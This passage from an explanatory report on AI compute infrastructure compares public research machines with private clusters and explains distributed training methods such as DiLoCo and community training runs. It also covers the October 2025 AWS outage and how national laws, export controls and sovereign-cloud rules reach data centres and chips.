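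None of the gigafactories exists yet. EuroHPC JU has extended the bidding, and its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) lists deadlines in December 2026 and February 2027. The winning sites should open within 18 months of signing contracts, according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*, so users will probably not get access until 2028 or later. Private consortia will run the sites and sell computing time to the public bodies. According to a document from the Council of the EU, researchers, public bodies, start-ups and industry will get access under specific conditions. Those conditions will matter because the investors supplying two thirds of the money will want paying customers.

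### How does a public machine compare with a private cluster?

Isambard-AI is large by academic standards. If its chips matched H100s in practice and all worked on one job, they could repeat SmolLM3's training in less than two days, or more than 200 times in a year. A programme of this size can therefore support many small models and adaptations of larger ones.

Isambard-AI cannot support training at the frontier. A single 48,000-chip contract of the kind SemiAnalysis describes covers almost nine times as many chips as Isambard-AI has. Those chips are also newer B300 GPUs, which rent for 3.7 times as much as H100s, so the gap in rental value is more than thirtyfold. The 90-day run on 200,000 H100s from the table would occupy all of Isambard-AI for nine years.

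*Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025) announced a twentyfold increase in the UK's AIRR capacity over five years. If leading private clusters keep growing at their recent rate, they will become about a hundred times as powerful over the same period. The AIRR would then be far more useful to researchers than it is today, but further behind the largest private cluster.

### Do cheaper training and open weights make the gap less important?

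Many researchers do not need a frontier-sized cluster. Hao and colleagues found that the papers they studied most often used Meta's open-weight Llama models. Only 13% of the papers focused on pre-training, the initial training of a model. The Swallow team needed only to adapt Llama, so it did not have to pay for the original training.

Careful data selection can also replace some computing. Stanford HAI notes that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, achieved similar results to xAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with almost 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to better data selection. However, parameter count is not the same as training cost, and a model can match another on some tests but not on others.

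Large clusters do not guarantee influential research either. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had 84–90% of the reported capacity each year from 2020 to 2023, but only 27–32% of the citations. After allowing for topic, year and conference, ten times as much hardware was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentage points in a paper's citation ranking.

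This is good evidence that an academic can do important work with a few GPUs. But the study covers only published papers. It leaves out projects that researchers abandoned for lack of chips, so it cannot measure how much research the field has lost this way.

Khandelwal and colleagues give an example of such a loss. Researchers at first credited the success of CLIP, a model that links images with text, to its particular training objective. It took three years for controlled experiments to show that the objective mattered less than they had thought. To test an explanation like this, researchers have to train several models from scratch under different conditions rather than adapt a finished one.

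Open weights also depend on companies' willingness to publish them. Of the 95 notable models in Stanford HAI's count for 2025, 45 were available through an API, the most common form of release, and 80 came without their training code. OpenAI and Anthropic have programmes that give outside researchers access to models, and *After the Award* (2026) cites several of these programmes. They can be enough for a public-interest researcher to test how a model behaves, but finding out how the training data caused that behaviour requires the data, the weights and enough chips to retrain the model.

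Improvements that make training cheaper help small groups reach a fixed goal, such as matching last year's small model, but frontier laboratories can use the same improvements and spend the savings on larger training runs. The gap in compute therefore matters less for building useful models than for studying or competing with the newest ones.

### Do public programmes depend on the same companies?

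The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) clearly depends on private companies to some extent. A 2025 notice, CPS-VO's *NSF Announces Funding to Establish the National AI Research Resource Operations Center*, counted 28 private-sector partners alongside 14 federal agencies. A company that donates cloud credits can offer fewer the next year, and researchers who use the credits learn that company's tools. Federal supercomputers give NAIRR some protection, so its exposure depends on how much of its computing time companies supply. Its future also depends on older public programmes. The NSF award behind ACCESS, which allocates supercomputer time to researchers across the country, ends in 2027.

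The UK and EU programmes depend on the companies more as suppliers than as donors. Nvidia cannot take back the chips in Isambard-AI to sell them to Microsoft instead. But the next machine will again need chips from a few American designers, which larger customers also want. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure hardware for the gigafactories. The European AI Forum, which represents more than 3,000 European AI companies, supported the plan's aim of making Europe less reliant on foreign technology providers in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026), and urged that the selection process protect that aim.

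Public ownership of the machines may also become less common. In July, the UK government added a "cloud access call" to its guidance on the *AI Research Resource* (2026), which suggests that commercial clouds will have a role there too. Renting could give researchers newer chips sooner than building a supercomputer would. The government would then have to compete with other customers for capacity, though with a larger budget than most start-ups.

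## How is one platform spread across many sites?

Disaggregation means placing the parts of a platform on separate machines, at separate sites or with separate owners. The maximum distance between two parts depends mostly on how much data they exchange and how long each can wait for it.

### From the next room to another company's building

Storage is the easiest part of a platform to separate from compute. Within a data centre, operators usually keep files on different machines from the accelerators. This lets them add disks without buying chips, and preserves a customer's data when the customer gives up its rented servers. The network can carry the traffic because training reads text slowly. SmolLM3's 24 terabytes of data, spread over 24 days of training, averaged only about 12 megabytes a second. Some functions remain central, because the operator's software still has to record where each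 file is, check who may read it and assign jobs to servers.

The next step is to keep copies in several buildings across a region. Many other AWS services rely on DynamoDB, an AWS database service. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, which covers an earlier outage, explains that DynamoDB divides each table into partitions and spreads them over many servers. Customers can keep further copies in other regions. But programs normally reach DynamoDB in a region through one shared network address, and AWS draws up a single plan for which machines handle requests to it.

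An operator can also lease buildings or whole clusters from other companies. Pilz and Heim estimated that a typical 20-megawatt data centre cost $100–200 million to build in 2023, excluding the computers. They also found that the largest colocation company, Equinix, had 11% of its market, while AWS had 34% of the cloud market. Cloud operators therefore had a wider choice of colocation companies than their customers had of cloud providers. The cloud operator keeps control of customer accounts, permissions and billing regardless of who owns the machines.

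Customers can spread their own systems in a similar way. Patel and Ng built a prototype that creates short-lived Kubernetes clusters in any cloud or on an organisation's own machines. Each team gets its own cluster, while the templates and security policies are managed centrally. This setup makes the software easier to move, but each team still has to find accelerators and transfer its data.

### Why do accelerators have to be close together?

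Splitting a single training run between distant sites is much harder. In the simplest method, data parallelism, several copies of the model each process a different part of a batch of text. Each copy produces a gradient, a list with one number per parameter that indicates how to change it. The copies average their gradients and all make the same change, so they remain identical. They do this at every step, and no copy can start the next step until the slowest machine has finished.

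Developers can also split up a large model by putting successive layers on different machines or dividing the calculations within a layer. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, explain that developers usually keep the second kind of split inside a server, where the links are fastest, because it requires the most communication. To show how fragile such a system is, they cite Meta's training of its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours.

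Suppose that two sites each hold a copy of a model with one trillion parameters, and that each number in the gradient takes up two bytes. The gradient is 2 terabytes, or 16 × 10¹² bits. Over a link of 100 gigabits a second, sending it takes

(16 × 10¹²) ÷ (100 × 10⁹) = 160 seconds.

If each training step takes 10 seconds of computation and the exchange of data between sites takes 160 seconds, the chips would be idle for 160 of every 170 seconds. The same exchange is quick inside a data centre because the data travels over many links at once. If each copy of the model is split over 64 servers, for example, each server sends about 31 gigabytes, which takes less than a second at the 42 gigabytes a second that Hugging Face measured between its servers.

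Now suppose that the sites exchange data only once every 500 steps. They compute for 5,000 seconds and then wait for 160, so the overhead is

160 ÷ 5,160 ≈ 3%.

To get the same overhead while exchanging at every step, they would need a link 500 times as fast, or 50 terabits a second.

The example is simplified. It counts the data once, but a common method of averaging moves about twice as much over each participant's link, which would raise the overhead to 6%. It also assumes that the link always runs at full speed and ignores the delay before data begins to arrive. Developers can reduce the overhead by compressing the data or by continuing to compute while it travels. Each site also needs enough chips to hold and train a complete copy of the model. The largest assumption is that the model learns as well when its copies train separately for 500 steps.

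### How does DiLoCo work?

Google DeepMind tested that assumption with a method called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, describe a cycle with four steps:

1. Every site starts with the same copy of the model and its own share of the training data.
2. Each site trains its copy for several hundred steps without contacting the others. It uses AdamW, a standard optimiser, which is a rule for turning gradients into changes to the weights.
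3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, and the sites average these differences.
4. A second, "outer" optimiser uses the average to update the shared starting copy. Every site receives the result and begins the next round.

If θ stands for the shared weights at the start of a round and θ₁ to θₖ for the weights at the *k* sites at the end, the average difference is

Δ = [(θ − θ₁) + (θ − θ₂) + … + (θ − θₖ)] ÷ k.

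For instance, one weight might start at 1.00 and end at 0.90, 0.94, 0.88 and 0.92 at four sites. The average difference is 0.09, so simple averaging would make the new weight 0.91. DiLoCo's outer optimiser, Nesterov momentum, also takes earlier rounds into account, so it can lower the weight further if those rounds lowered it too. Douillard and colleagues found that simple averaging performed poorly by comparison.

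In the main DiLoCo experiment, eight workers trained a model with 150 million parameters and exchanged data every 500 steps. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02, against 15.30 for conventional training with the same amount of computation and data. Lower perplexity means a model predicts text better. Exchanging data every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

The largest model in these tests had 400 million parameters, less than a seventh of SmolLM3's size. The tests were good evidence that the idea worked, but they could not show that it would work for a model thousands of times larger.

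Later work reduced the bandwidth needed for these exchanges and measured their effect on model quality. Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the weights into fragments and sends them at different times while training continues. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), this and a compact 4-bit number format reduce the required bandwidth by a factor of 100 compared with ordinary data parallelism. Epoch AI also cites a 2025 study of larger DiLoCo runs, in which going from one site to eight had the same effect on quality as cutting the training compute by a factor of 1.5. If that pattern continued, a run with 10,000 participants would need six times as much compute as a conventional one. That figure is a guess, because nobody has tested DiLoCo with anywhere near that many participants.

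### How do Google and Microsoft train across several data centres?

A company that owns its sites and the cables between them may not need DiLoCo. Google has connected large groups of TPUs within and across data centres and trained on them synchronously, with one copy of the model in each group, according to *multicluster training*, a page on Glenn K. Lockwood's website. This needs extremely fast private links, but it avoids any loss of quality from the copies diverging.

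The same page quotes two Microsoft executives. Mark Russinovich thought training across data centres, or even regions, was inevitable and might in some cases become the only feasible option. Scott Guthrie said Microsoft could combine Azure AI data centres around the world over its own wide-area network. These statements are evidence of what Microsoft can do and expects to do, but weaker evidence than a technical report on a finished model would be.

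Developers would use several sites mainly because few places could supply the 9 gigawatts of electricity projected for the leading system in 2030. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* sketches a 10-gigawatt training run over a dozen sites spread across thousands of kilometres. Epoch AI nevertheless expects developers to build single sites of several gigawatts before they spread training this widely, presumably because one site is simpler to run.

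Google's newest method is meant for slower links and less reliable hardware. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) drops the rule that all sites must finish a round together. Each site trains at its own pace and sends fragments of its model weights to a central synchroniser. The synchroniser needs an update from only one site to proceed, but it waits briefly for others if there is time. It then merges the updates, counting those from sites that have processed more text more heavily, and sends the result back to the sites.

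In a test with two generations of TPU running at different speeds, the synchroniser's short wait kept benchmark scores close to those of a fully synchronous run without leaving any site idle. The fully synchronous run averaged 54.4% on text benchmarks and 37.6% on image benchmarks. The scores were 55.3% and 37.0% with the wait, and 51.4% and 25.7% without it.

The method's main advantage is that a failure at one site does not stop the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated a system of 1.2 million chips in which each chip failed once a year on average, so a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With eight separate groups of chips, the system spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for conventional training that could continue with fewer chips after a failure. The resulting 5-billion-parameter model scored 69.8% on text benchmarks, compared with 70.1% for a conventional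 model trained without failures. However, the experiments used only thousands of real chips, and the failures were simulated.

Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that Google also used the method to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions, over links of 2–5 gigabits a second. At those speeds, one exchange of the model's full gradient would take between 38 and 96 seconds, assuming two bytes per parameter. Douillard's claim that the run was more than 20 times faster than conventional training over the same links is therefore plausible. In Google's tests on real hardware, models trained with the method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for conventionally trained models.

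The same announcement gives a useful-work figure of 27% for conventional training instead of 58%. The lower figure matches the paper's result for a system that cannot continue with fewer chips, so using it overstates the improvement over the best conventional method.

All four regions in this experiment belonged to Google, which allocated the machines with its own software, Pathways. Every site's updates passed through the central synchroniser.

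### Can independent owners train a model over the internet?

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes hyperscalers' training runs across several clusters from community runs over the internet. The two can use similar algorithms but are organised differently. Google can order all its sites to take part and pay for fast links between them. In a community run, participants own their machines and can leave at any time, and the organisers have to check that participants' contributions are genuine. A run with hundreds of owners would also be harder to monitor than one with a single owner.

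The table compares four community runs with the previous section's hypothetical frontier run of 90 days on 200,000 H100s. It estimates compute with the 6 × N × D rule for the community runs and with Hugging Face's planned chip speed for the frontier run. MMLU is a multiple-choice knowledge test on which guessing scores about 25%.

| Run | Model and data | Training compute | Participants | Quality |
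|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion parameters, 1 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²² FLOP | Up to 14 approved nodes | 33% on MMLU, against 42% for Llama 2 7B, which had twice as much data |
| Consilience | 40 billion parameters, 1.2 trillion tokens | 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP | Approved participants only | 24% on MMLU, no better than guessing |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion parameters, 1.1 trillion tokens | 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP | Open to anyone, up to 20 contributors a round | 67% on MMLU, against 66% for Llama 2 70B, which had almost twice as much data |
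| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion parameters, 500 billion tokens | 2.6 × 10²² FLOP | Open to anyone, 330 nodes in total | Training error close to that of a conventional run |
| Frontier example | Not specified | 3.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP | One owner | Not applicable |

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes its training run as the largest of this kind up to March 2026. The run still used only about a seven-hundredth of the compute in the frontier example. It was "open to anyone", but the organisers expected each participant to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, and few people have such a server at home.

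Participants trained for 20 minutes at a time and then uploaded a compressed summary of their changes to the model's weights. For each block of 4,096 weights, they sent only the 64 largest changes, each with 2 bits for its size and 12 for its position. That is 146 times less data than sending every change as a 32-bit number. Each exchange took 70 seconds on average, so the chips were computing for about 94.5% of the time.

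The reported connection speeds are harder to explain. With these settings, each participant has to download a total of about 37 gigabytes from the other 19 each round. At the stated limit of 500 megabits a second, that would take ten minutes, not 70 seconds. Either the participants had faster connections or the limit applied to something smaller than a whole server. The method may therefore need better internet access than the paper suggests.

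Covenant-72B beat Llama 2 70B on MMLU but scored lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6% against 84.3%). Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the models used different data and training recipes, so none of these scores isolates the effect of training over the internet. Llama 2 was also nearly three years old by the time of this comparison. Google's comparisons are more informative because both versions of each model had the same design and data.

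Pluralis-8B comes closer to the popular idea of volunteers pooling their computers, since most of its nodes were consumer GPUs. Each node held only some of the model's layers, so contributors did not need enough memory for the whole model. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the 40-day run without stopping it. According to Avraham and colleagues, the run processed 63% as much text per unit of compute as H100s in a data centre would have, so it needed about 1.6 times as much compute for the same training.

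### What stays central in a decentralised run?

Both open runs relied on central services. In Covenant-72B, a validator scored the participants' updates and chose which ones to include in each round. Participants exchanged files through Cloudflare's object storage, so the run relied on a large commercial network even though it was intended to reduce dependence on centralised infrastructure. In Pluralis-8B, a single service called the Authorizer admitted nodes and assigned them to parts of the model. Pluralis also hosted the services that monitored the run and saved its checkpoints.

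These functions need far less hardware than training, so another organisation could in principle take them over. But whoever operates them during a run can exclude a participant or halt the work. Avraham and colleagues say that no single party ever holds the complete weights. That may be true of the contributors, but it is less clear for Pluralis, whose services saved the checkpoints.

### Could community runs catch up with the frontier?

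In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest community runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as xAI's Grok 4. The compute used in community runs had grown about twentyfold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. At those rates, community runs would catch up in about five and a half years.

Epoch AI considers frontier-sized training runs over the internet technically feasible but doubts that they will happen, because it thinks the organisers will struggle to find enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, reached a peak speed that would allow a training run of about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days. That is over 40 times Covenant-72B's compute but only about 6% of the frontier example's. The Bitcoin network is a more optimistic comparison, since its owners have invested roughly $30 billion in equipment,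 enough to pay for a gigawatt-scale AI data centre. But they are paid for their work, and no community training project has yet offered rewards on that scale.

During the chip shortage, owners of B200s can rent them out at a high price, so a community training run has to match that price or appeal to people with other motives. Consumer GPUs have fewer competing uses in AI, and Pluralis-8B is an encouraging sign that they can contribute. But its training used 2.6 × 10²² FLOP, only about an eighth as much compute as SmolLM3's.

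### How could one empty record affect customers around the world?

Large clouds have central dependencies too. The AWS outage of October 2025 started in the single address plan for DynamoDB in us-east-1. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* explains what happened, with times in Pacific time.

A planning program decides which machines should answer requests to DynamoDB. AWS runs three copies of a second program, called an enactor, each in a different availability zone, to put these plans into effect. On the night of 19 October, one enactor was running unusually late. While it was still applying an old plan, another finished applying a newer one and began to delete outdated plans. The late enactor then replaced the newer plan with its old one, which the other enactor deleted. This left DynamoDB's address record empty at 11:48 p.m., and the programs could not repair it.

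The three copies protected AWS if a building failed, but two of them could still change the same record in the wrong order. When they did, engineers had to correct the record by hand, and they restored it by 2:25 a.m.

By then the fault had spread to EC2, the service that rents out servers. The software that manages EC2's physical machines uses DynamoDB to check each one every few minutes. When the checks failed, customers' existing servers kept running, but AWS could not reliably start new ones. Once DynamoDB was back, the software had so many machines to re-register that its attempts timed out before they were complete. AWS had no established procedure for this. Engineers limited incoming requests and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 a.m. AWS was beginning to launch new servers again.

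Many of the new servers had no working network connection because a backlog of network settings had built up. This caused a third failure, in the load balancers that distribute requests among servers. Their automatic health checks failed on machines that were still waiting for settings, and the system took usable capacity out of service. AWS says the event ended at 2:20 p.m., almost 12 hours after it fixed the original fault.

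A training run already under way on EC2 could have continued, but its owner would have had trouble replacing a broken server for most of the night and morning. A cluster the size of the one Meta used to train Llama 3, failing at the same rate, would have had three or four interruptions in 11 hours. A team with spare servers already running would have been much better off than one that planned to rent them when needed.

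Some customers could not sign in to AWS's management website in other regions. For about an hour and a half, customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries with their IAM logins in any AWS region, because Redshift looked up user groups through a service in Virginia. Those who used Redshift's local accounts were unaffected. Customers everywhere also lost access to AWS's support cases. The support system had switched to another region as planned, but received incorrect account data and locked out legitimate users.

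The us-east-1 outage disrupted services used by the general public. The messaging service Signal was down for hours, according to heise online's *AWS Outage*, and Amazon's own video and music streaming also failed. Afterwards AWS switched off the faulty address automation in all its regions until it could correct the error.

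## Which countries' laws reach the infrastructure?

A court order or a sanction can have effects far from the country that issues it, just as a fault in Virginia disrupted AWS customers around the world. A state may have authority over an AI platform because the chips or the data are on its territory, because the provider or the customer has its headquarters there, or because the chip technology came from there. These five grounds often apply to different countries.

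A state's officials can enter a data centre on its territory, seize servers or cut off the electricity. The state where a company has its headquarters can fine the company, prosecute its directors and order them to use whatever control they have over machines abroad. Under its export law, the United States also claims authority over American chips, and over many foreign chips made with American technology, even after their first sale. A company in Asia may therefore need permission from the US government to send chips it owns to another country.

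### One training run, five countries

Suppose a Chinese company rents 1,000 Nvidia GPUs in Johor, Malaysia, from a provider based in Singapore. The company keeps its training data, which include personal information about Europeans, in object storage in Germany.

| Ground | State | What it could compel | What it could not easily do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of the chips | Malaysia | The building's owner to admit inspectors, cut the power or give up the servers | Reach the original data in Germany |
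| Location of the data | Germany | The storage operator to preserve, produce or block the data | Recall a copy that is already in Johor |
| Provider's headquarters | Singapore | The provider to produce its records, close the account or stop the job | Enter the building without Malaysia's help |
| Customer's headquarters | China | The customer to hand over the model or stop renting abroad | Keep the servers running if someone else stops them |
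| Origin of the chip technology | United States | Suppliers to withhold chips, parts and support, and owners to obtain licences | Seize the chips in Johor |

Malaysia and Singapore could each halt the run within hours, Malaysia by acting at the building and Singapore by acting through the provider's control plane. Germany would have to act earlier, because the developer copies the data to Johor before training begins. American pressure would take longer to work, because installed chips keep working for some time without new supplies. China has the least control over the machines, but it is well placed to obtain the finished model, which belongs to a company under its authority.

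The states may also give contradictory orders. If Singapore's police told the provider to hand over the data in Germany, obeying them might break European law.

Real arrangements can come close to this example. The Straits Times' *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (2026) reports that Chinese companies have leased computing power in South-East Asia since the US barred them from importing advanced chips in 2022. The Business Times' *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (2026) relays a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, the Malaysian arm of Singapore's Megaspeed, operated Nvidia chips in Johor for the Chinese company Alibaba. A Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba had also financed Megaspeed, with Speedmatrix's equipment as security, so provider and customer may have been less separate than in the example. YTL, which owns the Johor data centre, said it was "completely untrue"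 that its sites had helped transfer chips to Chinese customers.

On 24 November 2026 the US added Megaspeed, Speedmatrix and five other companies to its trade blacklist. The US cannot order a Malaysian landlord to evict a tenant, but Malaysia said it would advise every data centre in the country not to host or serve the seven companies. The blacklisting may therefore have its quickest effect through Malaysia's decision to support it.

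States do not automatically cooperate with each other. The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling* reports that Singapore's authorities complained of having "received limited information or assistance" from the US when they investigated Megaspeed and other companies in 2025.

### Which countries host the chips?

*Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) points out that every state has authority over its territory, and that this is the easiest kind of authority to enforce. But a state can use it over AI development only if the chips are in its territory. To find out where the chips were, the three researchers listed every cloud region of AWS, Microsoft, Google and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent in October 2023. They noted which of five Nvidia chips customers could rent in each region and interviewed ten experts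 about the pattern.

They found 187 regions in 39 countries, counting Hong Kong separately from mainland China. Only 101 regions, in 30 countries, offered any of the five chips. China had 27 of these, the US had 22, and the other 28 countries had 52 between them. The H100, the most powerful of the five chips, was available in eight regions in the US and one in the Netherlands.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues sort countries by the best chip on offer. The "Compute North" is the US, China and 15 other countries with at least one cloud region that offered the H100 or the older A100, both suitable for training large models. The "Compute South" is 13 countries that had only the V100, a chip from 2017 that is more useful for running finished models. Every other country is in the "Compute Desert", which includes all the world's poorer countries and some rich ones, such as Norway. The names are only roughly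 geographical, since India is in the North and Switzerland is in the South.

Export controls explain why China had no H100s to rent, but not why Brazil had none. The interviewees suggested that new chips reach American data centres first, and that providers concentrate training capacity where the first large customers were. Developers can train models on another continent without losing much speed, but an application such as a voice assistant has to answer quickly, so its provider has more reason to run it near the users.

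The census has some large gaps. It counts regions rather than chips, because providers keep their chip numbers secret, so a region with a few dozen A100s counts as much as one with thousands. It also leaves out Google's TPUs, private clusters and public supercomputers. It puts Finland in the Desert, even though the country hosts LUMI, a European supercomputer with 11,912 AMD GPUs.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues argue that Compute North countries could require developers to have their data and algorithms audited before training. That is legally plausible, but their interviews suggest a practical obstacle. If developers can easily send training jobs abroad, a country with one suitable region may lose the work instead of influencing it. The US, with 18 A100 regions at the time, would be much harder to avoid.

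The location of data centres has also changed quickly. In 2023 the six companies had one cloud region in Malaysia, with V100 GPUs. By November 2026, 55 of Malaysia's 117 approved data centre projects were operating, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs tilt Malaysia’s data centres towards American giants* (2026). The Straits Times reports an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. The full 1.4 gigawatts is as much capacity as seventy typical new data centres had in 2023, although not all of it is for AI.

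### Hosting chips is not the same as controlling them

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (2025) extends the same three researchers' work from territory to ownership and supply. Compute sovereignty means a country's control over the computing power it relies on. The paper examines this control at three levels: whether AI data centres are on the country's territory, whether its own companies run them, and whether its own companies supply the accelerators. These levels correspond to three of the five grounds. The other two, the location of the data and the customer's headquarters, are not covered.

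The New York Times published some of the Oxford group's data in June 2025. American companies operated 87 of the world's AI computing hubs, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six. Many countries with AI chips on their territory therefore depend on a foreign operator, and most of those operators use chips from Nvidia.

By this standard, only the US clearly has control at all three levels. China has its own cloud companies and is developing its own chips, chiefly at Huawei. Even American control is incomplete, because TSMC manufactures Nvidia's chips in Taiwan with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. The Taiwanese and Dutch governments can also restrict exports, so "chip origin" may cover several countries.

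### Why does local storage not keep out foreign law?

The US CLOUD Act of 2018 is the best-known law that applies to providers based on where they are headquartered. It settled a dispute that began in 2013, when American prosecutors demanded emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Under the Act, a provider subject to US jurisdiction must produce data in its possession, custody or control, wherever it stores them. *Le CADA veut imposer la souveraineté cloud dans les administrations européennes* (2026), an article in the French trade publication Alliancy, notes that this includes servers in Europe. American investigators still need a warrant or another legal order for particular data, so the Act does not give them general access to those servers.

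European law can conflict with American orders for data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts transfers of personal data out of the EU, and a foreign court order does not by itself justify one. The order must normally be based on an international agreement, or the provider needs another legal basis for the transfer. A provider that ignores an American order risks punishment in the US, while one that obeys it may face a European fine of up to 4% of its worldwide turnover. The CLOUD Act lets providers ask a court to cancel or change an order in some of these conflicts, mainly when the other country has an agreement with the US.

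Storing the data in Frankfurt does not solve this problem, because the order applies to the company wherever it keeps the data. If managers in Seattle can tell German staff to copy a file, or copy it themselves through the control plane, the company still controls it. In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked a Microsoft executive whether he could guarantee that the company would never pass French citizens' data to the US government without France's consent. He said he could not, but added that this had never happened.

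If the customer alone holds the encryption keys, the provider can hand over only unreadable files. This works well for an archive, but a training cluster normally has to decrypt the data to train on it, and the finished weights may be more valuable than the data. Encryption also cannot stop a provider from closing an account.

### What happened to the prosecutor's email?

The International Criminal Court (ICC) in The Hague became the main example of that last risk. In February 2025 the US imposed sanctions on its chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, after the court had issued arrest warrants for Israeli leaders. American companies generally may not provide services to a sanctioned person. In May the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email account and moved to Proton, a Swiss service.

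Microsoft denied ever stopping or suspending its services to the court. It said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both statements can be true, because one person may lose an account while the organisation keeps its contract. It remains unclear whether Microsoft closed the account or the court did so to protect the rest of its service.

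The case is therefore weak evidence that the US government can switch off a foreign institution's cloud, and stronger evidence that sanctions can cut an individual off from an American service. It did not involve the CLOUD Act, which concerns the disclosure of data, and it made no difference whether the emails were stored in Virginia or the Netherlands. A sanctioned AI developer that rents GPUs in Europe from an American company would face the same difficulty and could lose a training run.

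Later that year the court decided to replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from Germany. This reduces its dependence on one American provider, but the sanctions can still affect its banks and other suppliers.

### What do sovereign clouds change?

American providers have responded with "sovereign clouds", services that limit foreign control over a customer's systems. The AWS European Sovereign Cloud in Germany has its own permissions and billing systems and its own European staff. AWS says the service can keep running if it loses its connection to the rest of the company. Microsoft promised in April 2025 to challenge in court any government order to suspend its cloud operations in Europe. That promise is useful, but Microsoft could lose, and its customers might be without service during the case.

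In another model, a European company runs American software. Thales controls S3NS, which uses Google's technology in France, while Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. The operator then has no American parent company, but it still needs software updates from its American partner. Customers can also choose a fully European provider, such as OVHcloud or Scaleway.

| Service | Chips and data | Provider's headquarters | Origin of the chips |
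|---|---|---|---|
| European region of a US cloud | Europe | United States | Mostly United States |
| US company's sovereign cloud | Europe | European subsidiary with a US parent | Mostly United States |
| European company running US software | Europe | Europe | Mostly United States |
| European provider | Europe | Europe | Mostly United States |

A customer that moves to one of these services is still subject to the laws of the country where it has its headquarters. An American company that moves its work to OVHcloud, for example, remains under American law. A European provider that does business in the US may also come under American jurisdiction, so choosing one reduces the risk but does not necessarily remove it.

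European providers' market share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there since, while three foreign hyperscalers control more than 70%, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026). Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* attributes Europe's dependence on the hyperscalers to their availability, capacity and ease of use. For a developer that needs thousands of accelerators at once, capacity may matter more than any difference in legal protection.

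### The EU wants to grade cloud sovereignty

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA) on 3 June 2026. It was still a proposal on 18 November, when European Parliament Research updated its briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Parliament and the member states must still agree on a text, and Mondaq's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) gives late 2027 as the target for adoption.

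CADA would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. The criteria are in an annex to the European Commission's proposal:

- At level 1, the provider has a legal establishment in the EU and keeps the infrastructure and customer data there, unless the public body requires otherwise.
- At level 2, staff must also be in the EU. A provider under foreign control has to show an auditor that its parent cannot obtain customer data, disrupt the service or make it apply foreign sanctions that European law does not recognise.
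- At level 3, staff must be EU citizens and foreign control is normally forbidden. The Commission can make exceptions for providers from countries it recognises.
- At level 4, there are no such exceptions, and foreign companies may not have effective control over the software either.

The sanctions test at level 2 would cover a case like the ICC's. A wholly owned subsidiary of an American company seems unlikely to pass it, because its parent has to obey US sanctions, though separate management and software that runs without the parent's help might persuade an auditor otherwise. According to Mondaq, American companies' sovereign clouds could reach level 2 or possibly level 3, depending on how the EU applies the rules. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, has said that the CLOUD Act makes the stricter levels "difficult to reach".

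Levels 1 and 2 mainly govern the location of the chips and data, while levels 3 and 4 also govern who controls the provider. No level changes the fifth ground, because the annex excludes hardware. A European cloud that runs entirely on Nvidia chips could reach level 4 and still need American approval for its next shipment. A recital, which explains the aims of the law, suggests that public buyers could award up to 15 of 120 points for European added value, including European hardware. The Commission does not want these points to decide the contract.

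The law would also have a limited effect on AI developers. Governments would assess which level each public service needs, and the Commission estimates that only 1% of services need level 4, according to Mondaq. A private company could still train its models on any cloud, although the Commission could later require companies in some critical sectors to assess and reduce their risks. Developers may gain more from another part of the proposal, which aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity in five to seven years. The new data centres would bring more chips under European territorial authority, whoever owned them.

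Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too strict or too weak. The Parliament's briefing reports that several European groups support it, while others, mostly from outside the EU, consider it discriminatory. Warso and Irion (2026), in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, argue that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo and that it treats dependence on foreign providers too much as a matter of information security. Their criticism applies best to the lower levels, where an American company can keep its customers if it reorganises its European business. It is less clear whether it applies to Level 3, because the Commission could use the exceptions to admit American providers or to keep them out.

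### Can a host state find out what its data centres contain?

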